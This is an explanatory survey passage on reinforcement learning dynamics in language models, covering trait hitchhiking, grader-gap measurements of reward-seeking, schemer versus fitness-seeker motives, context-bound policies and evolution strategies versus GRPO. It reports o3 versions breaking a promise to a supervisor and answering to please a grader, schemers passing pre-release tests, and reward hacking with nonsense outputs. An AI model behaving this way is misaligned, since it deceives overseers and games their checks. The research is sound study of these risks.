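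The formula does spread credit unevenly in one respect. The push on a chosen token's score is the advantage multiplied by one minus the token's probability. In the correct answer, a token the model had a 99% chance of choosing gets a push of 0.02, while one with a 20% chance gets 1.39. Most of the credit therefore goes to points where the model could easily have written something else. Advantages within a group also add up to zero, so if all four answers open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel.

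Everything that distinguishes the winner from the losers remains, including its accidental features. Separating the useful features from the accidental ones requires many more groups.

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, describes groups of 16 to 64 answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing a correct answer, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance.

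### How many bits a reward carries

If a model passes with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, which is the maximum, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. A rare success is informative, at 6.6 bits, but the 99 failures around it carry only about 0.014 bits each.

The same lecture describes training on more than 100,000 problems. With 16 answers to each of 100,000 problems, one pass produces 1.6 million rewards, which carry at most 200 kilobytes of information, or about 16 kilobytes at a pass rate of 1%. Worden estimated that selection has put about 100 kilobytes of design information into the human brain in total. GRPO corrects every parameter of a model that may have billions, but all the corrections derive from the small amount of information in the rewards about what the grader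 accepts. The high resolution of the update is therefore little evidence that the trainer knows precisely what each weight should do.

Reinforcement learning can still work well because the model starts with most of the abilities it needs. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed this in the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to a Chinese-language summary, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that earlier training on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to the final result. He added that learning to imitate text means matching every token, including many that don't matter, while a reward conveys only whether the answer was right. So a single bit may be enough to select a good way of reasoning that the model already uses occasionally, although it would be far too little to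 build one from random weights.

### Traits that spread with success

When each answer gets a single reward, training can spread habits that nobody chose to reward. Suppose a model gives eight answers, four right and four wrong, and a trait such as an apology in the first line appears in three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. The trait's share is 50%. If training kept only the right answers and resampled from them, that share would rise to 75%, even if apologising has nothing to do with being right. A real update is smaller. If it makes each right answer 10% more likely and each wrong answer 10% less likely, the share rises to 52.5%.

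Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that these changes follow the Price equation, with answers in place of organisms. An answer's probability after an update, divided by its probability before, takes the place of an organism's number of offspring. The change in the trait's average equals the covariance between this ratio and the trait, as long as the way the trait is scored doesn't change.

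The first experiment used GRPO to train a simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect reward. GRPO made this trait spread when it was more common among high-quality actions, and made it rarer when it was more common among low-quality ones.

Next, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In five training conditions, each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control condition had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran each condition three times, and each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

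They then gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. When training suggestions had been right 50% of the time, one of the three models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three did. In the other conditions, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The control models learned to do the arithmetic and got 99% of the questions right without a suggestion.

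These results are less like a useless gene's hitchhiking than the title suggests, because following a suggestion that is usually right does earn reward. Instead, they show how a local rule can block a better method. A model that always follows suggestions that are right half the time earns about half the possible reward. Judging by the control models, the same network could have learned to earn nearly all of it. But following suggestions earns reward from the first update, before the model has had time to learn the arithmetic. Once a model follows every suggestion, GRPO also has trouble correcting it, because all eight answers to a question are identical and get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. The form of the feedback was the same in every condition, but the accuracy of the suggestions determined whether following them earned enough reward for the model to learn the rule.

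Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on arithmetic word problems for 20 updates. They froze the layers that produced the features, so the features' activity could change only through changes in what the model wrote. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving afterward.

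The Price equation closely matched the measured changes in all these experiments. Because the equation is an identity and the calculation uses the model's probabilities after each update, the match shows that the researchers measured the terms accurately. They acknowledge that it doesn't let them forecast which traits will spread later in training.

### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

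Motives can spread in the same way as habits. The behavioral selection model, a framework some alignment researchers use, treats a network as a collection of computations that influence its actions. It predicts that a computation gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For example, if a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another AI model, then according to the framework, three kinds of motive could each earn the maximum reward.

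A fitness-seeker aims to be selected, or aims for something that directly causes its selection, such as reward. A schemer has a goal that being selected would help it achieve later. For instance, a model that wants to make paperclips for decades might score well in training so that developers deploy it with that goal intact. A kludge has a set of local motives, such as passing tests in one kind of task and getting a high score from the scoring model in another, which together produce the same behaviour as aiming for reward.

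Of the three, the kludge is closest to what the claim about separate corrections predicts, while scheming requires planning. But all three can earn the same reward, so arguments for one over the others must be based on something other than reward.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no reasoning about further ends. The usual argument for schemers is that many long-term goals would lead a system to behave well in training. Critics respond that counting goals is not a valid argument unless we also know which ones a network learns easily. A kludge is fast because local rules need little thought. But it has no suitable motive in a new training environment, where a general motive can earn more reward, so each new environment strengthens the general motive. However, if developers use only a few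 kinds of reward, one local motive for each kind may be enough.

Training also stops well before models find the behaviour that gets the most reward. Many current models never try some of the cheats that would raise their reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from text.

Developers add another round of selection when they test a model before releasing it. In one test, they offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful, and they give it the reward if it complies. A reward-seeker should accept, but a schemer that wants to be deployed should refuse. If developers reject the models that accept, they may remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers.

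### Variety and strategies that transfer

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to explore when reward-seeking should win. It divides a model's answers into those that reason about how to get reward and those that simply attempt the task. Let *p* be the share of reward-seeking answers, and let *a* and *b* be the success rates with and without such reasoning. The average reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If the trainable quantity is the log-odds of reward-seeking, the policy gradient is

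*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)

With success rates of 60% and 40%, this is 0.05 when half the answers are reward-seeking but only 0.002 when 1% are. A rare strategy therefore spreads slowly even if it works better. Each approach also improves with practice, and the direct approach gets 99% of the practice at the start, so it can catch up and eliminate reward-seeking's advantage before reward-seeking becomes common.

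Training on several environments changes this if the lessons transfer. Asking what the grader is likely to check can help with both coding and geometry, while a trick for sorting lists doesn't help with geometry or most other coding. In the toy model, more varied training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking starts out more successful on average than the direct skills and transfers at least as well. Greater variety can also make up for a lower starting share. When variety and starting share are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line. This is probably because the push in the formula above is almost proportional to *p* when *p* is small, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times the help from other environments.

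The toy model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve the reward-seeking answers, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. It also includes no penalty for the extra reasoning. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking only adds a layer on top of the ordinary skill, training should improve the skill and drop the layer. Another noted that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't a form of reward-seeking. The mathematics applies to any strategy that transfers enough, whether that is planning, checking one's work or doing sums correctly.

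In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. They tested it in several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

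Computation has to be held fixed because the number of updates per environment then falls as environments are added. If 10,000 updates are spread over ten environments, a rule that helps in only one gets about 1,000 of them, but with 1,000 environments it gets about ten. A strategy that helps everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases. This is the division by *N* in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 formula, applied to training that starts with a capable model. Evaluating a model in many environments therefore seems to favour general strategies, as in the claim about natural selection, but it can do so even when every parameter gets its own correction.

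### Does reinforcement learning make models follow the grader?

A model that wants to please its grader can behave exactly like one that wants what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

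They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One set of documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of code and developers who preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, without any mention of the preferences in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

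grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the developers prefer it

For example, if the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Using two opposed authorities matters because a model might adopt a style just from reading a lot about it. Both copies read about both styles, so that effect should largely cancel.

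The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured authority each time. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These figures are differences between two rates, although the paper's summary gives them as percentages, so they don't mean that the model cheated 86% of the time. A similar experiment with Kimi K2.5 produced a much smaller change, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly.

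The main test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Their responses to pairs of other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the trend was not a general increase in obedience.

Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only with that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, it did so 9% of the time. An earlier version's rates were 40% and 24%. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents' main effect was the drop to 9%. The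 late version could behave honestly, but mostly did so after reading that honesty would be rewarded.

These results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run, but they don't show that reinforcement learning always increases it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference in results could come from the amount of training, its variety or something else. Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of training environments, so their study doesn't test the prediction from the toy model. They also stress that a model may seek reward in some contexts and rely on ordinary habits in others.

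### Reward-seeking without planning

Neither the toy model nor the measurements show that these systems plan. In comments on *Physics of RL*, Steven Byrnes objected that the discussion was combining the question of whether a system plans ahead with the separate question of whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as part of the world it can act on. His example is an AI health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

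| | Treats grading as fixed | Treats grading as something it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Devises a scheme to force the user to exercise | Devises a scheme to take control of its reward signal |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Pressures the user by chance, earns more reward and gradually makes it a habit | Interferes with its reward by chance and gradually makes it a habit |

The Sokoban networks show that a model can plan without aiming to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues describe a late version of o3 that did aim to satisfy its grader, in a case that took hardly any planning. It was asked for a random odd number, along with stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. This required an understanding of the situation, but a model can follow a rule such as "find out what the grader wants and do it"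 across a very wide range of tasks without comparing the results of different actions.

The grader gap could result from either such a rule or a plan to maximise reward. Testing for planning would require something like the blocked corridor. Researchers could make the model's usual way of getting reward from the grader stop working and see whether the model predicts which of several new actions will succeed.

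### Context-bound policies that survive training

Reinforcement learning can also leave narrow policies intact and change only how often a model uses them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained it to imitate two characters responding to multiple-choice science questions. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. After this training, the model imitated each character about half the time.

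They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead made the model answer as Bob and refuse questions labelled A. The model had the knowledge to answer either set, so training had selected a policy that happened to include refusing the other set. The refusal spread by hitchhiking in the strict sense, since it never occurred in training and did nothing to earn the reward.

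More varied training did not remove the problem. In a larger version with six labels and 20 characters, each character answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on questions labelled A, D and F. It adopted the one character that answered all three, reached about 60% accuracy on them and refused everything labelled B, C or E. Varied training had favoured the policy that covered the whole training set, but it didn't create one that answered all six kinds of question.

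Repeated updates did not help either. The researchers trained another model to imitate characters that answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model mostly used the 2024 character. Training on questions from 2025 moved it mostly to the 2025 character, and training on questions from 2026 moved it to the 2026 character 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

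Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these policies into the models, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. But they are a counterexample to the idea that one score for a whole answer must push a model towards a general method. Selection can only favour policies that a model already produces or can reach by small changes, and in these experiments the general policy wasn't one of them.

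The same paper analyses what happens when several policies earn the same reward. If a policy has share *w*_i and average reward *r*_i, gradient ascent pushes its score by *w*_i(*r*_i − *r̄*). For example, three policies might have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, where the first two always succeed and the third always fails. The overall average *r̄* is 0.9, so the pushes are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09. The first policy's lead over the second grows, although both earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

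In simple models of natural selection, by contrast, two types of organism that leave equal numbers of offspring stay in the same proportion, apart from chance, so the first two policies would keep their ratio of two to one as the third disappeared. Here the form of the update does matter. If a planner and a bundle of rules solved every training problem equally well, this kind of selection would preserve their ratio, while a policy gradient would increase the lead of whichever was more common at the start.

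## Images and circuits: the internal structure left by evolution and by gradient descent

Two policies that earn the same reward can work very differently inside, and so can two networks that draw the same picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of such networks. One network in each pair evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, and the other learned by gradient descent to copy its picture. The evolved networks were much better organised inside. This may be because selection on whole systems favours general methods while gradient descent favours local rules, but the two processes also differed in other ways.

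### How the networks draw

Each network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's coordinates *x* and *y*, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs three numbers that set the colour. Each neuron's activity also depends only on the pixel's position, so researchers can draw it as a picture too and see how the network builds the final image.

The neurons use a mixture of functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A neuron that computes 2e^(−*x*²) − 1 gives 0.56 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. Any later neuron that receives *x* only through this one will have the same output at mirrored points on the left and right sides.

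A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then made the next 15 by mutating the networks that generated the parents, and also recombining them if there were several. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections, so networks started small and grew. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding.

Kumar and colleagues studied a skull, a butterfly and an apple from the site. They rewrote each evolved network in standard layers without changing what it computed. Then they took a second network with the same layers and functions but random starting weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the same image, using its error across all 65,536 pixels. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals.

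### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight opened the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem around. In the copies, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The paper shows examples chosen to present both kinds of network at their best, and the researchers also published the full set.

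Kumar and colleagues call a representation unified if the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, as when the same weights shape both halves of the skull. They call it factored if independent features stay separate, so that the mouth can change without changing the eyes. The opposite is a fractured, entangled representation. The copied butterfly was fractured because the network built its left and right wings separately, and the copied apple was entangled because the same neurons handled the stem and the body. Kumar and colleagues liken this to the partial rules that language models use for arithmetic.

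Examining neurons one at a time could miss organisation in the copies that lies in combinations of neurons, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between the evolved skull and its copy. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes such organisation in networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, where most neurons served both of two unrelated tasks but the tasks used separate combinations of neurons. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the copied skull's activity along its main directions of variation, which made it look only slightly tidier. They also changed weights in random combinations, and the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways while the copy still fell apart.

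### Which difference mattered?

Picbreeder users judged whole pictures, while gradient descent corrected every weight. Gradient descent also had the finished skull as its target from the start, but the users had no fixed target, so someone breeding an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

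Woolley and Stanley (2011) used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human selection. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at fracture. Like the originals, these networks grew from small ones and evolved by selection on whole networks, so neither condition is enough to produce the originals' compactness. However, a large network is not necessarily fractured, and comparing weight sweeps directly would provide stronger evidence.

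This result fits the finding that small mutations follow the same average slope as gradient descent when the score is fixed. The match is loose because Picbreeder's algorithm also adds neurons, and the mathematics behind that finding covers only small changes to weights.

People's taste probably also contributed. They tend to like symmetry, and may choose pictures that seem likely to lead somewhere interesting. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder using AI models that can interpret images, instead of people, to choose the pictures. It then varied the weights of one resulting skull network. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually remained a recognisable skull, but no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes. Some of the organisation can therefore arise without people making the choices. But the AI models may have absorbed human taste from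 their training data, so this doesn't show that taste is irrelevant.

Other follow-ups kept gradient descent but changed the network's structure. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find picture-generating networks with reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. Kumar and colleagues copied the skull network's sparse, evolved wiring and trained it from random weights, but all three attempts failed to reproduce the picture.

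Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network trained to compress the first one's internal activity. In one version, it must compress each neuron's picture into two numbers. The first network is trained both to draw the butterfly and to make its activity easy to compress. Regular patterns compress better, and in the successful runs, neurons were more symmetrical than under ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

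| Process | Feedback | Fixed picture as target | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder with people choosing | Choices among whole pictures | No | Mostly unified and factored |
| Picbreeder with AI models choosing | Choices among whole pictures | No | Fairly smooth, less neatly factored |
| Evolution towards a Picbreeder image | One score per network | Yes | Larger networks, perhaps fractured |
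| Ordinary gradient descent | A correction for each weight | Yes | Fractured and entangled |
| Gradient descent with a compression penalty | A correction for each weight | Yes | More regular in successful runs |

Evolution lost at least some of its advantage when it had a fixed target, and gradient descent improved when training also rewarded regularity. Open-ended search is therefore a more likely cause of the advantage than selection on whole networks. Kumar and colleagues also avoid blaming gradient descent itself, and they expect fracture in evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed objective. Nobody has yet tested an open-ended search that uses gradient descent throughout.

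### What the structure is good for

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the organisation helps with later learning. They used gradient descent to train networks that draw a skull to open its mouth gradually and then close it, training only on the part of the picture around the mouth. After 30 cycles, the evolved network still drew the rest of the face well, while the face drawn by a conventionally trained network had degraded.

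The targets came from varying one of the evolved network's own weights, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but that weight was not among those that changed most. The evolved network also held up better over many cycles when the targets were a new open mouth and a smaller nose made by an image-editing model. Every kind of network forgot a lot when the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, so reusable structure helped only with changes that suited it.

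Two further tests give evidence about where the structure comes from. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting, apparently because gradient descent built new, unrelated features out of them. This somewhat supports the idea that growing from a small network helps, although small networks trained conventionally also forgot more than the evolved ones. In the other test, the researchers trained new butterfly networks by gradient descent with a penalty for treating mirror-image points differently, which reduced forgetting by 47% compared with ordinary training. The researchers supplied the symmetry through the penalty, so gradient descent did not have to discover it.

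Sheppard and colleagues found that their compression penalty helped on a task that didn't involve images. In transformers trained with weight decay to do division modulo 97, the best version of the penalty cut the median time to generalise from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same version generalised in only six of eight runs, and another version in only one.

### Circuits under changing goals

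The case for evolved structure also rests on an older experiment with changing goals. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small electronic circuits and neural networks, either towards one fixed goal or towards goals that kept changing but shared subproblems. The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. A typical pair of goals was

G₁ = (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*)

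G₂ = (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*z* XOR *w*)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Both goals require the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. A circuit's fitness was the fraction of input combinations for which it gave the right output. With four inputs there are 16 combinations, so a circuit with 12 right answers scored 0.75.

The neural networks had a similar task. Their input was a grid four pixels wide and two high, and they had to detect certain patterns on the left and right sides. One goal required a pattern on both sides, and the other required a pattern on either side.

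To measure modularity, Kashtan and Alon looked for the division of a network into groups that gave the highest value of

*Q* = Σ_s [*l*_s/*L* − (*d*_s/2*L*)²]

Here *L* is the total number of connections, *l*_s is the number inside group *s*, and *d*_s is the number of connection ends in the group. The second term is the share of connections expected inside the group by chance. Suppose a network has 11 connections and two equally connected groups. With five connections inside each group and one between them, *Q* is 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41. With three inside each and five between them, *Q* is 0.05. Kashtan and Alon then rescaled *Q* so that 0 corresponds to a typical random network and 1 to the most modular network possible.

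Evolution produced tangled circuits when the goal was fixed, even though the goal consisted of separate subproblems. When the goal kept changing, evolution produced modular circuits, with a part for each subproblem the goals shared and a small final part that changed with the goal. These circuits adapted quickly to each switch. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching moves the population to a region where good solutions to the different goals lie close together.

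Both groups of circuits received one score per circuit, so single-score feedback can't by itself explain the modular structure. *Facilitated Variation* (2008), a follow-up with the same type of circuit, reports that the results held with and without recombination. The important variable was the sequence of goals, which is closer to evaluation breadth than to signal resolution.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

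The effect is fragile. A project on modularity described in *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022), a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, repeated the pattern-detection experiment with a genetic algorithm. The networks did not become modular under either fixed or changing goals, at any mutation rate or population size the team tried. The team used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original and did not repeat the logic-circuit experiment, so this was only a partial failure to replicate. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. In the gene-network model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of parameters.

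The 2022 team's explanation is that repeatedly swapping the same two goals selects for networks that switch quickly between them, and a tangled network might happen to do this as well as a modular one. That tangled network would be much less useful for a long series of new combinations of the same subproblems.

One reader tested this idea by using gradient descent to train networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks learned to add the digits, and others learned to compute *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are the digits and *a* and *b* changed at random every ten passes through the data. The reader then replaced one digit and measured the relative change in the network's internal activity. The average was 0.68 for plain addition and about 20% lower, at 0.55, for the varying task. This suggests that networks trained on the varying task kept the two digits more separate,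 but there were only about four runs of each kind, and some other runs with varying goals failed to learn. The measure would also fall if the network responded less to its input.

Limiting connections seems to be a more dependable way to get modules. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to perform well with few connections. These networks were significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and adapted faster when the goal changed. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a single network trained on five calculations, including *a* + *b*, *ab* and *a*(*a* + *b*), with training that encouraged sparse connections. Groups of weights specialised in particular calculations, and a group could still do its calculation after the researchers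 removed the rest of the network.

But separate wiring doesn't always mean separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) gave each of two sparsely connected subnetworks its own digit, and found that the subnetworks did not necessarily specialise in their own digits. Different measures of wiring can also give different results. Researchers who had reported modularity in ordinary gradient-trained networks found no more modularity than expected by chance when they used a different measure.

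### Reusable parts and planning

None of these networks plans, because none of them predicts the results of possible actions. A picture network calculates a colour from a position, and a logic circuit calculates an output from its inputs. The evolved skull network is a well-organised rule for drawing skulls. One of its weights opens the skull's mouth, but that weight doesn't give the network a goal that opening it would serve.

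Many modular systems in biology don't plan. Kashtan and Alon's examples of biological networks include the network that controls gene activity in the bacterium *E. coli*. Modular structure is therefore weak evidence of a planner, even when selection on whole organisms produced it.

Reusable structure could still make a planner more general. Suppose a rat stores one map of a maze and uses it for every journey. When someone blocks a corridor, one correction to the map changes every route through that corridor. If the rat instead has separate fragments of the map for finding food, finding water and escaping from cats, it may learn to avoid the blocked corridor on the way to food and still run into it when a cat appears. It would be planning both times, but what it learned while looking for food would not carry over to escaping.

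The 2022 project proposed an experiment to link changing goals more directly to planning. An agent in a small two-dimensional world would pursue different objectives that all required the same navigation skills. If training produced one navigation system that could accept any of these objectives, it would be closer to a general planner than the Sokoban network, whose goal never changed. The team described the experiment as only a vague idea. To separate the effect of changing goals from that of the kind of feedback, researchers would have to train the agent both by gradient descent and by scoring whole networks, then test it on objectives it had never pursued.

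## Language models tuned by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning

Researchers have varied the form of feedback while keeping the starting language model and the task the same, tuning the model either by gradient descent or by scoring whole networks. The models had already learned to predict text by gradient descent, so these experiments compare only the last stage of training.

### Thirty copies per step

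In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy (ES) to tune models with billions of parameters. They mostly used 30 perturbed copies per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks of at most a few million parameters. Each copy answered the training questions and got one score, and the researchers standardised the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update. Each copy always wrote its most probable next word, so the scores differed only because the weights did.

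The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qwen-2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, reached 60.5% with ES and 32.5% in the better of two runs with GRPO. A later version of the paper added another implementation of GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

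| Qwen-2.5 model | Before tuning | GRPO, original runs | GRPO, added run | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| 7B | 31.2% | 54.2% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |

Switching implementations closed nearly all of the gap between GRPO and ES for the smallest model. A large gap remained for the 3B model, but the added runs used default settings and might have improved with tuning.

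Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' ES code and got a different ranking. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. On Countdown, the 1.5B Qwen model peaked at 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% with ES and 31.0% with GRPO for the same model, so the results differed more between the two papers than between the two methods. The only wide gap between methods was on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, which reached 15.2% with ES and 37.6% with GRPO.

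Qiu and colleagues' later version also covers mathematics and puzzles. On standard mathematics tests, models tuned by ES did about as well as models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers chose which ES checkpoints to present partly by their scores on those same tests. The puzzle results are more striking. ES raised a 14B model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, where a solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, and the 3B model's score from 2.5% to 69.5% on four-by-four Sudoku (the appendix gives 2% to 66.5%). Cognizant, the company behind the work, concludes that ES is useful well beyond its first test tasks. That seems right, but the puzzle experiments did not include a matching reinforcement learning run.

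### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. They trained a 7B model to give concise answers. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right, so a single meaningless symbol would score as well as "8" in reply to "3 + 5 =".

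GRPO sometimes exploited this loophole by producing short strings of nonsense, unless the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. ES did not, even without a penalty. Its best setting earned an average reward of 0.919 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.911 for the best GRPO setting that avoided hacking. The ES model also stayed closer to the original. Its KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ, was about half that of the GRPO model.

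Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why ES did better. The first is that GRPO chooses every word partly at random, so it has many chances to hit on an odd answer that scores well. The second is that ES improves the average score of many networks with slightly different weights, so a hack that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to that average. Averaging would not protect against a hack that all these networks share. The first reason fits a point from the previous experiments on reasoning models, that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a cheat the model never tries. If that reason explains ES's advantage, ES might lose it with a model that already tends to cheat.

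The experiment used only two training questions and eight test questions. It is reasonable evidence that ES avoids one kind of degenerate output, but little evidence of whether a coding agent would tamper with its tests. It also doesn't show whether either model had come to care about the grader.

### Similar accuracy, different weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, examined how the two methods change the weights. They tuned Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training examples.

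| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20.5% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 86.6% |
| ES, 100 steps | 75.1% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 87.2% |
| ES, 300 steps | 78.6% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 88.1% |

ES won all four with 300 steps, but Hoy and colleagues estimate that this took 11 times as much computation as GRPO. Even 100 steps took 3.7 times as much. The results show that ES can match GRPO's accuracy, but they don't show that it can do so with as little computation.

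They then trained the model on the four tasks in turn, using 100 ES steps for each. At every stage, the ES model was 87 to 107 times farther from its starting weights than the GRPO model. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with only 2% to 4% for ES.

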